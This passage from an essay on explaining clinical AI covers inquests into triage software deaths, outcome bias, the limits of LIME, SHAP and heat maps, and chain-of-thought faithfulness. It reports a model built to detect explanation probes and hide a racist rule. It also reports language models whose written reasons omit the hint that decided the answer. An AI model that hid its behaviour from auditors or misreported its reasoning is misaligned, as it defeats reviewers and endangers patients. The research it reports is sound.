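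Because people had written the rules, NHS England could tell the coroner in September 2025 exactly where the systems differed. If a caller mentioned blue skin or lips, MPDS treated it as a sign of ineffective breathing. NHS Pathways didn't ask about blue skin or lips, so they couldn't trigger category 1 in that system. This explanation is as faithful as the strong form could require, and it identified a possible fix.

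Six months later, NHS England (2026) changed its account in a letter to the coroner. It wrote that the two systems gathered information differently but would both have put a child in Theo's condition, fighting for breath and drifting in and out of full consciousness, in category 1. It concluded that neither system needed changing, and argued that sending the fastest ambulances to every patient with any blueness could delay help for the sickest. It did not explain why NHS Pathways had produced category 2 at the time. Entering the answers from the recorded calls into the 2022 version of the software might have shown why, so a re-run could have helped the coroner even though the rules were readable.

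The coroner also had trouble finding anyone who could compare the two systems. The organisation that supports MPDS reviewed the calls its own system had handled but couldn't comment on NHS Pathways, and NHS England couldn't comment on MPDS.

Readable rules helped more after the death of Oliver Shelley, who was 17. His parents called 999 in July 2024 and reported a rash, vomiting, reduced consciousness and their fear of meningitis. The call handler couldn't decide which of the listed symptoms to prioritise, and asked colleagues whether the software had a meningitis pathway. Henderson (2026), the coroner, concluded in *Oliver Shelley* that the lack of a sepsis pathway put future callers at risk. A reviewer can notice a missing pathway by reading the rules. A neural network has no separate pathways, so the nearest equivalent is to run it on the records of patients who had sepsis and count how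 many it ranks too low.

Some failures have nothing to do with the content of the rules. At Hull Royal Infirmary, sepsis treatment for Garth Pretorius began about 24 hours late, and the coroner found that the delay contributed to his death. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Garth Pretorius Prevention of future deaths report* (2026), an independent expert testified that it was unacceptable for the emergency department to use two different triage systems at once, and that one of them, the Manchester system, is validated. Reviewers could ask whether a kiosk was used alongside a different triage system, and whether it had been validated, without examining its model.

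### Why reconstruction fails

A clinical review needs the physical evidence to be preserved. Luke Barnes died at Royal Papworth Hospital after tubing became disconnected from a device supporting his heart. Clarke (2026), whose law firm represented the family, reports in *Family Calls For Lessons To Be Learned After Inquest Into Death* that the hospital discarded the equipment before independent experts could examine it. The coroner could not determine how the tubing came loose.

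A routine software update can have the same effect without anyone at the hospital noticing. HIMSS's *Successful Patient Incident Investigations of Intelligent and Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a session at a health technology conference, advised investigators to secure the "as-was" state of every system involved before automatic updates or reconfiguration change it. That state includes the surrounding equipment. If the hospital bought new blood pressure cuffs or reordered the complaint menu after the death, version 4.2 would receive slightly different data for a patient exactly like her, and a test on the live kiosk could mislead the reviewers.

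Systems built on language models are even harder to reconstruct. Their output depends on the prompt, meaning the instructions someone typed or a developer wrote in advance, and reviewers can't re-run the case if nobody saved it. These systems also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and only a record made at the time can establish which one the woman got. If the system ranked her priority 4 in 97 of 100 re-runs, the reviewers would have found a consistent error. If it did so in only 3, she was unlucky, and a single re-run would probably have suggested, wrongly, that the system had handled her case correctly.

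The maker may also refuse to cooperate. In *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025) cite trade secrets and non-disclosure agreements among the obstacles to transparency. They mention Bickley and Torgler's suggestion that owners of confidential systems share insights without full disclosure. The kiosk's maker, for example, could keep the model but run the reviewers' tests while an independent expert watches. The hospital would have to write that into the purchase contract, since it will have little bargaining power after a death.

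### What investigators have found so far

The fullest published investigation of clinical AI in use comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national network of hospitals and clinics. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined two general-purpose chat tools that the department had approved for use with patient information. The tools draft notes and summaries, so their outputs are advisory. The review began with a general risk to patients rather than a particular death.

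The inspectors counted 135 prompts in one app where staff shared them, and 79 were clinical. The VA didn't select or test these prompts, and it couldn't tell afterwards which medical records a chat tool had helped to write. The inspectors then searched a safety reporting system that receives about 180,000 submissions a year and found no mention of AI.

The tools may have harmed nobody, but the inspectors had good reason to doubt that the reporting system would have picked up any harm. The AI lead at the VA's patient safety centre told them that a safety manager might file an incident under what happened to the patient without recording that a chat tool was involved. The VA had imposed testing and monitoring on a separate AI tool that drafts notes, while its leaders compared the chat tools to search engines. The inspectors rejected the comparison because chat tools write new text rather than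 find existing pages. After their warning, the VA's safety centre planned to add an AI category to the reporting system and teach staff to recognise AI as a contributing factor in root cause analyses.

Pennsylvania's safety reports can also leave out AI's involvement. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events*, Taylor (2025) explored the state's database of safety events and found very few reports that described AI as a cause or contributing factor. The Patient Safety Authority (2025), which collects the reports, warned that the true number could be higher, since its analysts may miss AI's involvement if the person reporting doesn't mention AI or name the product. Reporting in England may be no better. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* announces an investigation of software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes. The investigators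 saw signs that the routes for reporting AI incidents were too immature to rely on, and they expect to publish their findings in summer 2027.

The triage kiosk's errors would be even easier to miss than a chatbot's, because a nurse who misfiles a chatbot's error at least knows that a chatbot was involved. If a patient waits too long and deteriorates, staff may record a delay in a crowded department, which is common, and nobody will connect it to a ranking that no clinician looked at.

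### What hospitals should preserve

Weightmans' *When AI Comes To The Coroner's Court* (2026) advised British hospitals in November 2026 on how to prepare for inquests into AI-related deaths, which were still mostly a prediction. The firm expects coroners to ask what part the system played, whether its output was "advisory or determinative", how much human oversight the hospital expected, and whether anyone had raised concerns beforehand. It tells hospitals to be ready, possibly years after the event, to identify the product, the version that was running and its influence on later decisions.

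The firm's list of what a hospital may need to find and preserve is long:

- the AI's own records, summaries and recommendations
- audit trails and system logs
- implementation records and governance papers
- risk assessments, hazard logs and clinical safety documents
- staff training materials
- monitoring records
- data protection assessments

Most of these concern what the hospital knew about the risks and what it did about them. The list includes neither an explanation of the model's reasoning nor a working copy of the model. *AI in healthcare and implications for inquests* (2026), by another law firm, Hill Dickinson, recommends keeping version histories and usage logs but doesn't recommend keeping a copy of the model either. A hospital that followed both firms' advice could prove that version 4.2 ranked the woman, but if the maker had since deleted that version, nobody could find out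 what would have changed her ranking.

Hospitals would need to keep all this for a long time. Weightmans says an inquest takes about 31 weeks on average to conclude, but Theo Tuikubulau's inquest concluded almost three years after his death, and six months after that the coroner was still asking how the software worked.

### Do doctors explain themselves any better?

Opponents of a strict withholding rule often point out that doctors also explain their decisions afterwards. If a triage nurse had given the woman priority 4, reviewers would have asked why, and the nurse would have reconstructed the reasons already knowing that the patient had died. Nobody could have checked that account against what the nurse was thinking at 18:10.

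A nurse can still do things for a review that software can't. The nurse might remember that the woman mentioned shivering, or that no cubicle was free. A coroner can ask follow-up questions, compare the answers with colleagues' evidence, and hold the nurse to those answers. Hill Dickinson expects that one of the first difficulties at an inquest will be working out who can "speak" for an AI system. An engineer can describe the software in general, and a manager can explain why the hospital bought it, but neither made or witnessed the decision to give this patient priority 4.

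Reviewers can, however, rerun software with a different main complaint to see whether the priority changes. They can't do this with a nurse's decision, let alone repeat it for all of last year's patients. The comparison with doctors weakens the case for demanding a faithful account from every model, because medicine has never had one from its staff. But it doesn't excuse a hospital that keeps neither a log nor the model, because reviewers would then have no one to question and nothing to test.

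### Judging a decision when the outcome is known

Reviewers know the outcome of the case, and this affects their judgement of people and machines alike. Psychologists use the term outcome bias for giving the result too much weight when judging the decision that came before it.

For *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong and wrote a twin for each that was identical except for the outcome. If the real patient's injury was temporary, the injury in the twin was permanent, and vice versa. They randomly divided the originals and twins into two sets and gave them to 112 practising anaesthetists, who didn't know the purpose of the study. The anaesthetists rated the care in each case as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

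Experienced specialists in the field rated the same care differently depending on the injury. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it was changed from permanent to temporary. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

Later experiments have found smaller effects in the same direction. In a 2023 experiment described in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 Dutch supervisors of trainee GPs scored diagnostic decisions in short written cases that differed only in the outcome given in the last sentence. The average score was 6.26 out of 10 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. A score of 5 or below counted as insufficient.

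Lea and colleagues gave 212 members of the public, healthcare staff and safety experts three invented incidents, each with an investigation's findings. On a five-point scale, participants rated staff responsibility at 2.99 when the patient came to little or no harm and 3.25 when the patient died. The share of healthcare staff who recommended something punitive rose from 12.7% to 25.4%. Experts were less affected overall, but 6 of the 41 chose a punitive measure after little or no harm, and 10 did after a death. The bias doesn't always appear. In a survey based on malpractice cases, changing the patient's outcome made little difference to whether physicians thought the patient should have been referred to a specialist.

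Participants in Lea's experiment also thought it more important to investigate when the patient had died (4.73 out of 5) than when there was little or no harm (4.09). That is understandable, but the severity of harm is a poor guide to which of a kiosk's decisions to investigate. If the software had ranked ten feverish people too low in the month before, and all ten had recovered, reviewers could have found the same fault while the woman was still alive.

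Explaining the model wouldn't protect reviewers from outcome bias and might make it worse. "Back pain lowered her priority" sounds damning after her death, but it would have sounded sensible if she had only strained a muscle. A fairer test would be to take her chart as it stood at 18:10, mix it with the charts of forty other patients from ordinary evenings, and ask triage nurses from another hospital to assign each patient a priority without telling them what happened to anyone. If nearly all the nurses put her at priority 2, the software made a bad decision by the standards of that evening. If half chose priority 4, the reviewers would have to consider that a nurse might well have left her waiting too.

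## Do the explanations AI systems give show how they decided?

A panel of outside nurses could tell the hospital whether priority 4 was a bad ranking. To find out why the software produced it, the hospital would probably turn to a post-hoc explanation. The three common kinds are feature attribution, which scores how much each input mattered; heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the output; and reasoning that a language model writes out in words. Researchers have been testing for about a decade whether these explanations match what the model did.

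### Giving each input a score

The reviewers who re-ran version 4.2 altered one item in the woman's record at a time to see whether the priority changed. Feature attribution automates this process, making far more alterations and summarizing the results as one number per input.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a method called LIME. Given the woman's record, LIME would make thousands of altered copies, one with a pulse of 101 and another with a different complaint, and run the black box on each. It would then fit a simple formula to the outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, giving most influence to the copies closest to her real record. The weights in that formula are the explanation. They describe the model's behaviour only on records similar to hers. They also depend on which copies LIME happened to generate, so a second run can give somewhat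 different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned that users should not overlook this uncertainty.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed a year later, borrows from game theory. In the 1950s Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings fairly among players who had contributed different amounts. In SHAP the inputs are the players, and the winnings are the difference between this patient's predicted risk and a baseline. The score for input *i* is:

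φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, *S* is any set of inputs that leaves out *i*, and |S| is the number of inputs in *S*. The model's prediction when it has only the inputs in *S* is v(S), and the sum runs over every such set. The formula gives the average change in the prediction when input *i* is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time.

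For example, suppose a model predicts the risk of sepsis from heart rate and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very sick people. For one patient, it predicts a risk of 0.10 with neither measurement, 0.30 with lactate alone, 0.20 with heart rate alone and 0.60 with both. The two measurements can be added in two orders, and each order gets a weight of one half.

| Order | Lactate adds | Heart rate adds |
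|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
| Heart rate first | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | **0.30** | **0.20** |

The scores add up to 0.50, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.60. This is one of three properties that single out Shapley's method, according to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022). The other two are that a missing input scores zero and that an input's score never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. Lundberg and Lee showed that only one additive scoring method has all three.

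### What the scores leave out

A reviewer can see from these numbers that both measurements raised the patient's predicted risk and that lactate raised it more. A reviewer who thinks a fast heart rate should have counted for more than a lactate result can start by questioning that weighting.

But the Shapley scores don't show that the two measurements worked together. Lactate alone adds 0.20 to the predicted risk and heart rate alone adds 0.10, yet both together add 0.50. The extra 0.20 comes from the combination, and Shapley's method splits it evenly, giving scores of 0.30 for lactate and 0.20 for heart rate. A second model might predict 0.10 with neither, 0.40 with lactate alone, 0.30 with heart rate alone and 0.60 with both. Its two effects simply add up, but its scores are also 0.30 and 0.20. If the hospital calls a nurse whenever the risk reaches 0.35, a patient with high lactate and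 a normal heart rate would get a nurse under the second model, which predicts about 0.40, but not under the first, which predicts about 0.30. A reviewer who had only the scores couldn't tell which model the hospital was using.

The scores also depend on the baseline, the value used in place of a missing measurement. A pulse of 108 is high compared with healthy adults at rest, but less so in an emergency department where the average might be 95. Two analysts could choose different baselines and get different scores for the same patient from the same model, without either making a mistake.

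The scores also don't show whether an input should have had the influence it did. For the pneumonia model that had learned to treat asthma as protective, a negative score for asthma would have correctly described how the model used that input.

SHAP usually estimates the scores, because calculating them exactly takes four predictions for two inputs but more than a million for twenty. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* notes that the general-purpose way of estimating them assumes that the inputs are independent of one another and the model is linear. Vital signs aren't independent, since a fever usually raises the pulse, so the method can run the model on combinations that real patients rarely have.

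### When the methods disagree

If someone doubts one explanation and asks for a second, the two often differ. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree, such as about which inputs mattered most or whether an input pushed the prediction up or down.

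They then compared six methods on four datasets, none of them medical. One dataset, COMPAS, has seven facts about each criminal defendant. When the methods explained a neural network's predictions of who would reoffend, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the seven facts in partly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on news articles, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which regions mattered (a correlation of 0.90), but two methods that score single pixels hardly agreed at all (0.001).

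Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with these tools. In 86% of responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. A later paper, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), describes training models with the aim of making explanation methods disagree less about them. This would make data scientists' work easier, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

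LIME and SHAP can also disagree and both be right. Suppose the kiosk's estimate of a patient's risk stops rising once the pulse passes 100. If LIME's altered copies of the woman's record all had a pulse close to 108, the differences in pulse would not change the estimate, and LIME would give pulse a weight near zero. SHAP would compare 108 with a typical pulse of perhaps 80 and give pulse a large score. LIME's result describes what a slightly different pulse would have done, while SHAP's describes what set her apart from the average patient. A hospital that sent the daughter only one of these results would mislead her unless it also explained what the result measured.

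### Models built to fool the explanation

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest developer could control what these methods report. They built a model that classified COMPAS defendants purely by race, and then disguised it. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial records, which tend to look different from real ones, so Slack and colleagues trained a detector to tell the two apart. The model then applied the racist rule to real records and a harmless rule, based on a made-up, irrelevant input, to artificial ones.

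With the model disguised this way, LIME ranked the irrelevant input as the most important for every test defendant, and race appeared in the top three about as rarely as any other input. The disguise was less effective against SHAP. It worked for 84% of defendants with one irrelevant input, and with two it kept race out of first place for 67%. The detector used against SHAP also sometimes misclassified real records as artificial, so the disguised model matched the original's decisions on only 91% of the test cases. Researchers are still working on defences, and *SHLIME* (2025) proposes one.

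This doesn't show that ordinary explanations are that wrong, since the model was built to deceive. It matters for a hospital because the company that sells the kiosk may also supply the explanations, and has an interest in how they look. The reviewers' own re-runs should be harder to fool as long as the altered records stay realistic. A woman of 58 with a fever, a fast pulse and "fever" as her complaint could easily be a real patient, so a detector would have little basis for flagging her record as altered.

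### Heat maps

An image's inputs are its pixels, and a list of a million scores would be useless, so heat maps show the scores as colours laid over the picture. The simplest kind calculates how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Grad-CAM, which is popular in medical imaging, uses a late stage of the network's processing and produces soft patches of colour. A third approach covers part of the image and checks whether the output changes.

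Even a perfect heat map shows only which part of an image influenced the model, without identifying the feature that mattered. If the lower right lung is red, the model might have responded to fluid, the edge of a rib, or the brightness of that corner of the image.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether some heat maps depended on the model at all. They took a trained network and replaced what it had learned with random numbers, one layer after another. A map that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is removed. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same even when the whole network was random. In a second test, they shuffled the labels on the training images, so that the network could only memorise them, and compared its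 maps with those of a properly trained network. If a CT scan's map looks the same after a network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map can't have been explaining how the scan related to the diagnosis.

Some of the failing maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines the objects in any picture without using a model. This helps to explain why the maps looked convincing, since an outline of a bird appears to show that the network detected the bird.

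A follow-up, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), found that the results depended on the images in the test. When each image contained several objects and only one of them determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed after all. This weakens the case against that method, but passing shows only that the map depends on the model in some way, and nobody has a set of correct maps to compare it with.

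Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared heat maps with radiologists' outlines instead. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a set of chest X-rays, and their outlines served as the correct answers. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings to show how closely experts agree. Saporta and colleagues tested seven heat map methods against the first two radiologists' outlines and chose the best, Grad-CAM, for a full comparison. They counted only images in which the network had correctly detected the finding.

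On average, the heat maps' overlap with the correct outline was 26.6% lower than that of the second group of radiologists. On a more lenient test, which measured only whether the hottest point fell inside the outline, the maps scored 29.4% lower. They did worst on lung lesions, which are often small, where their overlap was 76.2% lower. Their overlap was higher than the radiologists' on two findings, including consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung. When a journal published the final version in October 2022, Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reported that heat maps might not be ready for use in clinics.

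The experiment doesn't measure how unfaithful heat maps are, because it can't separate errors in the map from cases where the network really responded to the wrong place. For example, the network was excellent at detecting medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers (an AUC of 0.969), yet the hottest point on the map fell on the device only 36% of the time. Perhaps the network recognised patients with devices by something else in the picture, in which case the map was accurate and revealed a fault in the network. Saporta and colleagues say that it is difficult to know whether the map or the network was wrong.

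These maps have had little testing in the specialties that use them. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a 2026 review, found 14 studies of explanation methods for breast X-rays. Five checked only whether the explanations looked plausible, seven measured their quality on the original data, and two tested them on data from elsewhere. None measured how the explanations affected the work of the people reading the images. In a benchmark the review cites, Grad-CAM scored 0.41 on the hottest-point test.

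### When the model writes its own reasons

Most of the newer medical systems use language models, which can give their reasons in ordinary sentences. This written reasoning, called a chain of thought, normally comes before the answer, so in principle the answer could depend on it. But if the answer is already determined when the writing starts, the reasoning is a post-hoc explanation even though it appears first.

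In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that for written reasoning to be faithful, each step should matter to the answer, the answer should depend on the steps, and the text should leave out nothing decisive. They also want the steps to be sound, though they accept that a text can faithfully report bad reasoning. In one of their examples, researchers traced the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59, and found that it combined a rough estimate with something like a memorised table. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

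*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct medical tests of commercial models. The models were ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, all released in 2025 and since superseded. They answered 100 questions from a medical licensing exam and, for each step of their reasoning, quoted the words in the question that supported it. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps.

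Part of this result has an innocent explanation, which is that exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. A doctor who recognises a kidney infection from fever, back pain and a urine test might well reach the same diagnosis with any one of them missing. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing single steps gives only a lower limit on how much the reasoning matters. They also found that blacking out evidence corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoiled right ones, but each model had originally got only 8 to 14 questions wrong, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

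In their other main test, which is harder to dismiss, they added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models picked that option 74% to 85% of the time, and accuracy dropped by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did, and gave medical reasons for an answer they mostly would not have given without it. A subtler hint, always putting the right answer in the same position, had little effect. In a triage system, the hint might be a receptionist's note that the patient's pain was "probably muscular". The system's written reasons could cite her pulse and temperature without mentioning the note, even if the note decided her place in the queue.

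Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, ran a much larger study, with 14 models, four sets of medical questions and about 364,000 generated answers. They changed details that a careful reader should notice, such as the patient's age or sex, whether a symptom was present, or whether a condition was mild or severe. In 72.9% of these cases, the reasoning didn't mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same. For example, one question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When they changed "acute" to "chronic", a model's reasoning still discussed the acute illness.

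Two clinicians checked 197 of the changed questions and judged that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them. So the models were usually right to keep their answers, and the problem is their reasoning. Accuracy also stayed about the same when the written reasoning was damaged or the models were told to skip it, which again suggests that their answers depended little on it. The figures ranged from 26% for one model to 96% for another. Eleven of the 14 models were small and freely available. The other three were commercial and their reasoning wasn't available, so Xu and colleagues could study only their answers. The study therefore doesn't show whether a leading system that a hospital might buy today gives reasoning this detached from its answers.

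Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to how researchers use hints, because reasoning that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete without being false. Any short text has to leave out most of what a large network does. On general-knowledge questions, the hint test labelled at least 80% of the reasoning they collected unfaithful. Yet other tests of the same texts, such as making a model unlearn a single step, showed that in some models more than half contained at least one step that affected the answer. Models were also more likely to mention one kind of hint when given more attempts. When the hint came from a supposed Stanford professor, one model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts about 90% of the time. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was buried in the question's formatting.

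This is a fair correction to the claim that written reasoning is only decoration, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge that hint tests can overstate the problem. But it offers less reassurance to clinical reviewers, who would have only the one text the system wrote at 18:10, not 16 of them. If that text left out what decided the ranking, it would matter little to them whether they called it unfaithful or incomplete.

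The most convincing check would be to trace what happens inside the model, as researchers did with the sum. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found no clinical study that had done this, and called faithfulness the clearest gap in how people evaluate medical reasoning. Some developers have trusted the written reasoning without this evidence. Barez and colleagues used a language model to sort 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought, and 14 of the 35 about medicine relied on that reasoning as a true account of how the system worked.

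*Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) suggests that faithfulness may matter less than all this implies. When people answer for their actions, others judge the explanation they offer, because nobody can see into their heads. A model's stated reasons could serve as evidence in the same way, even if the model produced them after deciding. That fits the middle form of the withholding rule, which requires only medical reasons that a reviewer can test against the chart. But the comparison fails for later decisions. A nurse who says that back pain lowered the woman's priority can expect questions if the next patient with back pain goes straight in. If a written reason didn't drive the software's ranking, reviewers can infer little from it about how the software will rank the next patient.

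### False understanding, or a useful lead?

The best-known argument against requiring explanations in medicine is *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, which Babic, Gerke and colleagues published in Science in July 2021. They point out that most post-hoc methods use a second, simpler algorithm to imitate the black box, and people read the imitation. If the imitation were perfect, the hospital could use it instead of the black box. So it must be wrong for some patients, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. People who read it think they understand the model when they don't, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding".

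They add that tiny changes to an image can produce a very different explanation, which would not reassure doctors. They also doubt that such explanations help to hold anyone accountable, because modern systems often chain several black boxes together and an investigator would have to combine several partial accounts, each with its own errors. A legal requirement to explain would also exclude models that are hard to imitate, and in image analysis those may be the accurate ones. They would prefer regulators to ask for good clinical trials instead.

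Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reached a similar conclusion a few months later. They describe how explanations can fail for decisions about individual patients, which are the decisions the daughter or a coroner would want explained. They recommend testing models thoroughly, both where they were developed and elsewhere, and warn against requiring explainability for clinical use.

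The argument from imitation fits LIME better than SHAP. In the two-input example, 0.30 and 0.20 exactly describe how the model's predictions change. Readers go wrong when they infer more than that, for instance that lactate would also add 0.30 to the next patient's risk. Better training for readers could reduce that problem, but it wouldn't help with the other failures, such as the hint that goes unmentioned.

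The main reply to Babic and colleagues is that an explanation can be useful without being reliable. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) gives a standard example of a model that sorted online messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. It was right on 92.4% of the messages held back for testing, which would have satisfied most people. LIME showed that the model relied on a quirk of that collection, so it would have been of little use on other messages. Heat maps also showed that the COVID-19 models had learned to recognise hospitals.

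These explanations worked because someone could check the suspicion afterwards. If a heat map highlights a text marker in the corner of an X-ray, a researcher can cover the marker and see whether the diagnosis changes. It doesn't matter much if the method is often wrong, because ruling out a false lead takes only an afternoon. In the triage case, the reviewers' own tests find only the patterns they think to look for, and these explanations could suggest others. SHAP scores for all of last year's patients might have ranked "main complaint" highest for people with fevers, and a few re-runs would have shown whether it belonged there. Babic and colleagues likewise accept that researchers can use many rough explanations to generate ideas for testing or improving a system.

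Even if the scores had ranked pulse and temperature highest, the hospital would have had no good reason to be reassured, because a sensible-looking explanation can come from a faulty method or a dishonest supplier. An explanation method known to be wrong, say, one time in five would still be good for finding faults, but it would be a poor basis for telling a bereaved daughter why her mother waited. Other experiments have tested the separate question of how explanations affect clinicians who see them before they act.

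The strong form of the withholding rule currently effectively bans black-box systems, because no post-hoc explanation method can guarantee a faithful account of every decision.

### Models that need no second account

Suppose the kiosk had used a short scoring rule that gave one point each for a temperature above 38 °C, a pulse above 90, an upper blood pressure reading of 110 or less and an oxygen level of 95% or less, and two points for a breathing rate above 20. Anyone with five points or more would see a nurse at once. The woman would have scored six. If the daughter asked why her mother went straight in, the hospital could show her the sum. Nobody would need to test whether that explanation was faithful, because the sum would have produced the decision.

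A reviewer could easily see that the rule has no points for shivering, and could work out which patients would fall just short of five. But the rule doesn't include the reasons for its thresholds, and showing that five points is a better cut-off than four would take data on patients.

Interpretability is also a matter of degree. Babic and colleagues point out that even a simple statistical formula takes some training to read. *MedicalPatchNet*, a chest X-ray system from 2026, is partly interpretable. It scores each small square of the image separately and combines the scores, so a map of the squares shows exactly how much each one contributed. But a neural network produces each square's score, and nobody can follow its steps. The system was nearly as accurate as a standard network (an AUC of 0.907 against 0.908 on ten findings), though it is disputed whether interpretable models can generally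 match the accuracy of standard ones.

Babic and colleagues have doubts about explanations, but they would sometimes insist on an interpretable model. Their example is a system that decides which patients with kidney damage get a limited number of dialysis machines, a choice much like the liver transplants that Rueda and colleagues discussed. There they would give up some accuracy for rules that everyone can see in advance. They would not do this for software that detects irregular heartbeats, because there accuracy matters more than understanding. The kiosk does both kinds of task, estimating how sick each person is and then deciding who goes first.

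Developers of systems that take in free speech or text may soon be unable to choose a readable model over a black box. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree, and proposes using a readable model to control it instead. The language model would turn what a person says into a fixed set of facts. A network of explicit probabilities, written and approved by experts, would then reason from those facts, and anyone challenging a decision could point to the exact step they disputed. Leonelli admits that the translation from speech into facts is the least certain part of the design. If the language model recorded the woman's shivering as "feels cold", the network would apply its probabilities correctly but to the wrong fact.

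## Do explanations help clinicians catch wrong recommendations?

Supporters often defend the withholding rule by arguing that a clinician who can see why a system recommends something can stop a bad decision. If the system had recorded the woman's shivering as "feels cold", a nurse who read its reasons in time might have noticed the mistake. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) describes how this should work. A doctor sees, for example, that the software treated some worrying laboratory results as harmless, weighs that against everything else known about the patient, and decides not to trust the prediction.

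Explanations can help clinicians catch wrong recommendations only if a clinician reviews the decision before it takes effect, and nobody does that at the kiosk. To get this benefit, the hospital would have to restore the nurse's check, which would make the ranking advisory again. Experiments on clinicians therefore show how well a restored check might work. They also show whether people can test a system's medical reasons, which they must be able to do for the middle form of the rule to work.

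### A biased AI and a revealing heat map

One of the most direct tests is a 2023 JAMA study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician worked through nine short case descriptions with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. Every patient had acute respiratory failure, and the clinicians had to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two cases came with no AI input, six with an AI's predictions, and one with advice from an invented colleague.

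The researchers randomly chose 226 of the clinicians to see heat maps with the AI's predictions, while the other 231 saw the predictions alone. Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and others came from models the team deliberately trained to be biased, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heat maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

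Without AI, the clinicians got 73% of the diagnoses right. The table shows how far their accuracy moved from there.

| Source of the predictions | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy far more than the accurate model raised it. Heat maps recovered only about two points of the loss, and Healthcare Dive reports that this difference was not statistically significant. Without heat maps, most of the loss came from lower specificity, as clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients didn't have. The kiosk made the opposite error when it reassured everyone about a seriously ill patient.

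Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the heat maps obvious and expected clinicians to notice that something was wrong with the model. The heat maps pointed to the fault and the clinicians still followed the predictions, so unfaithful explanations don't account for their errors. The result therefore counts more heavily against the strong form of the withholding rule than a study of misleading explanations would have.

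Heat maps require the reader to infer a lot, though. A doctor who sees colour over a patient's bones has to work out that the model is using bone density as a proxy for age and overestimating the likelihood of pneumonia in old people. A sentence saying "pneumonia is likely because the patient is 83" would have made the fault plainer, but the experiment didn't test one. Cinà and colleagues argue that explanations of predictions from patient records may be easier to check than heat maps, because clinicians know what a blood glucose result means. The kiosk's inputs are of this kind, so a triage nurse who read "main complaint back pain lowered the priority" would know what to question.

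### Why people follow wrong advice

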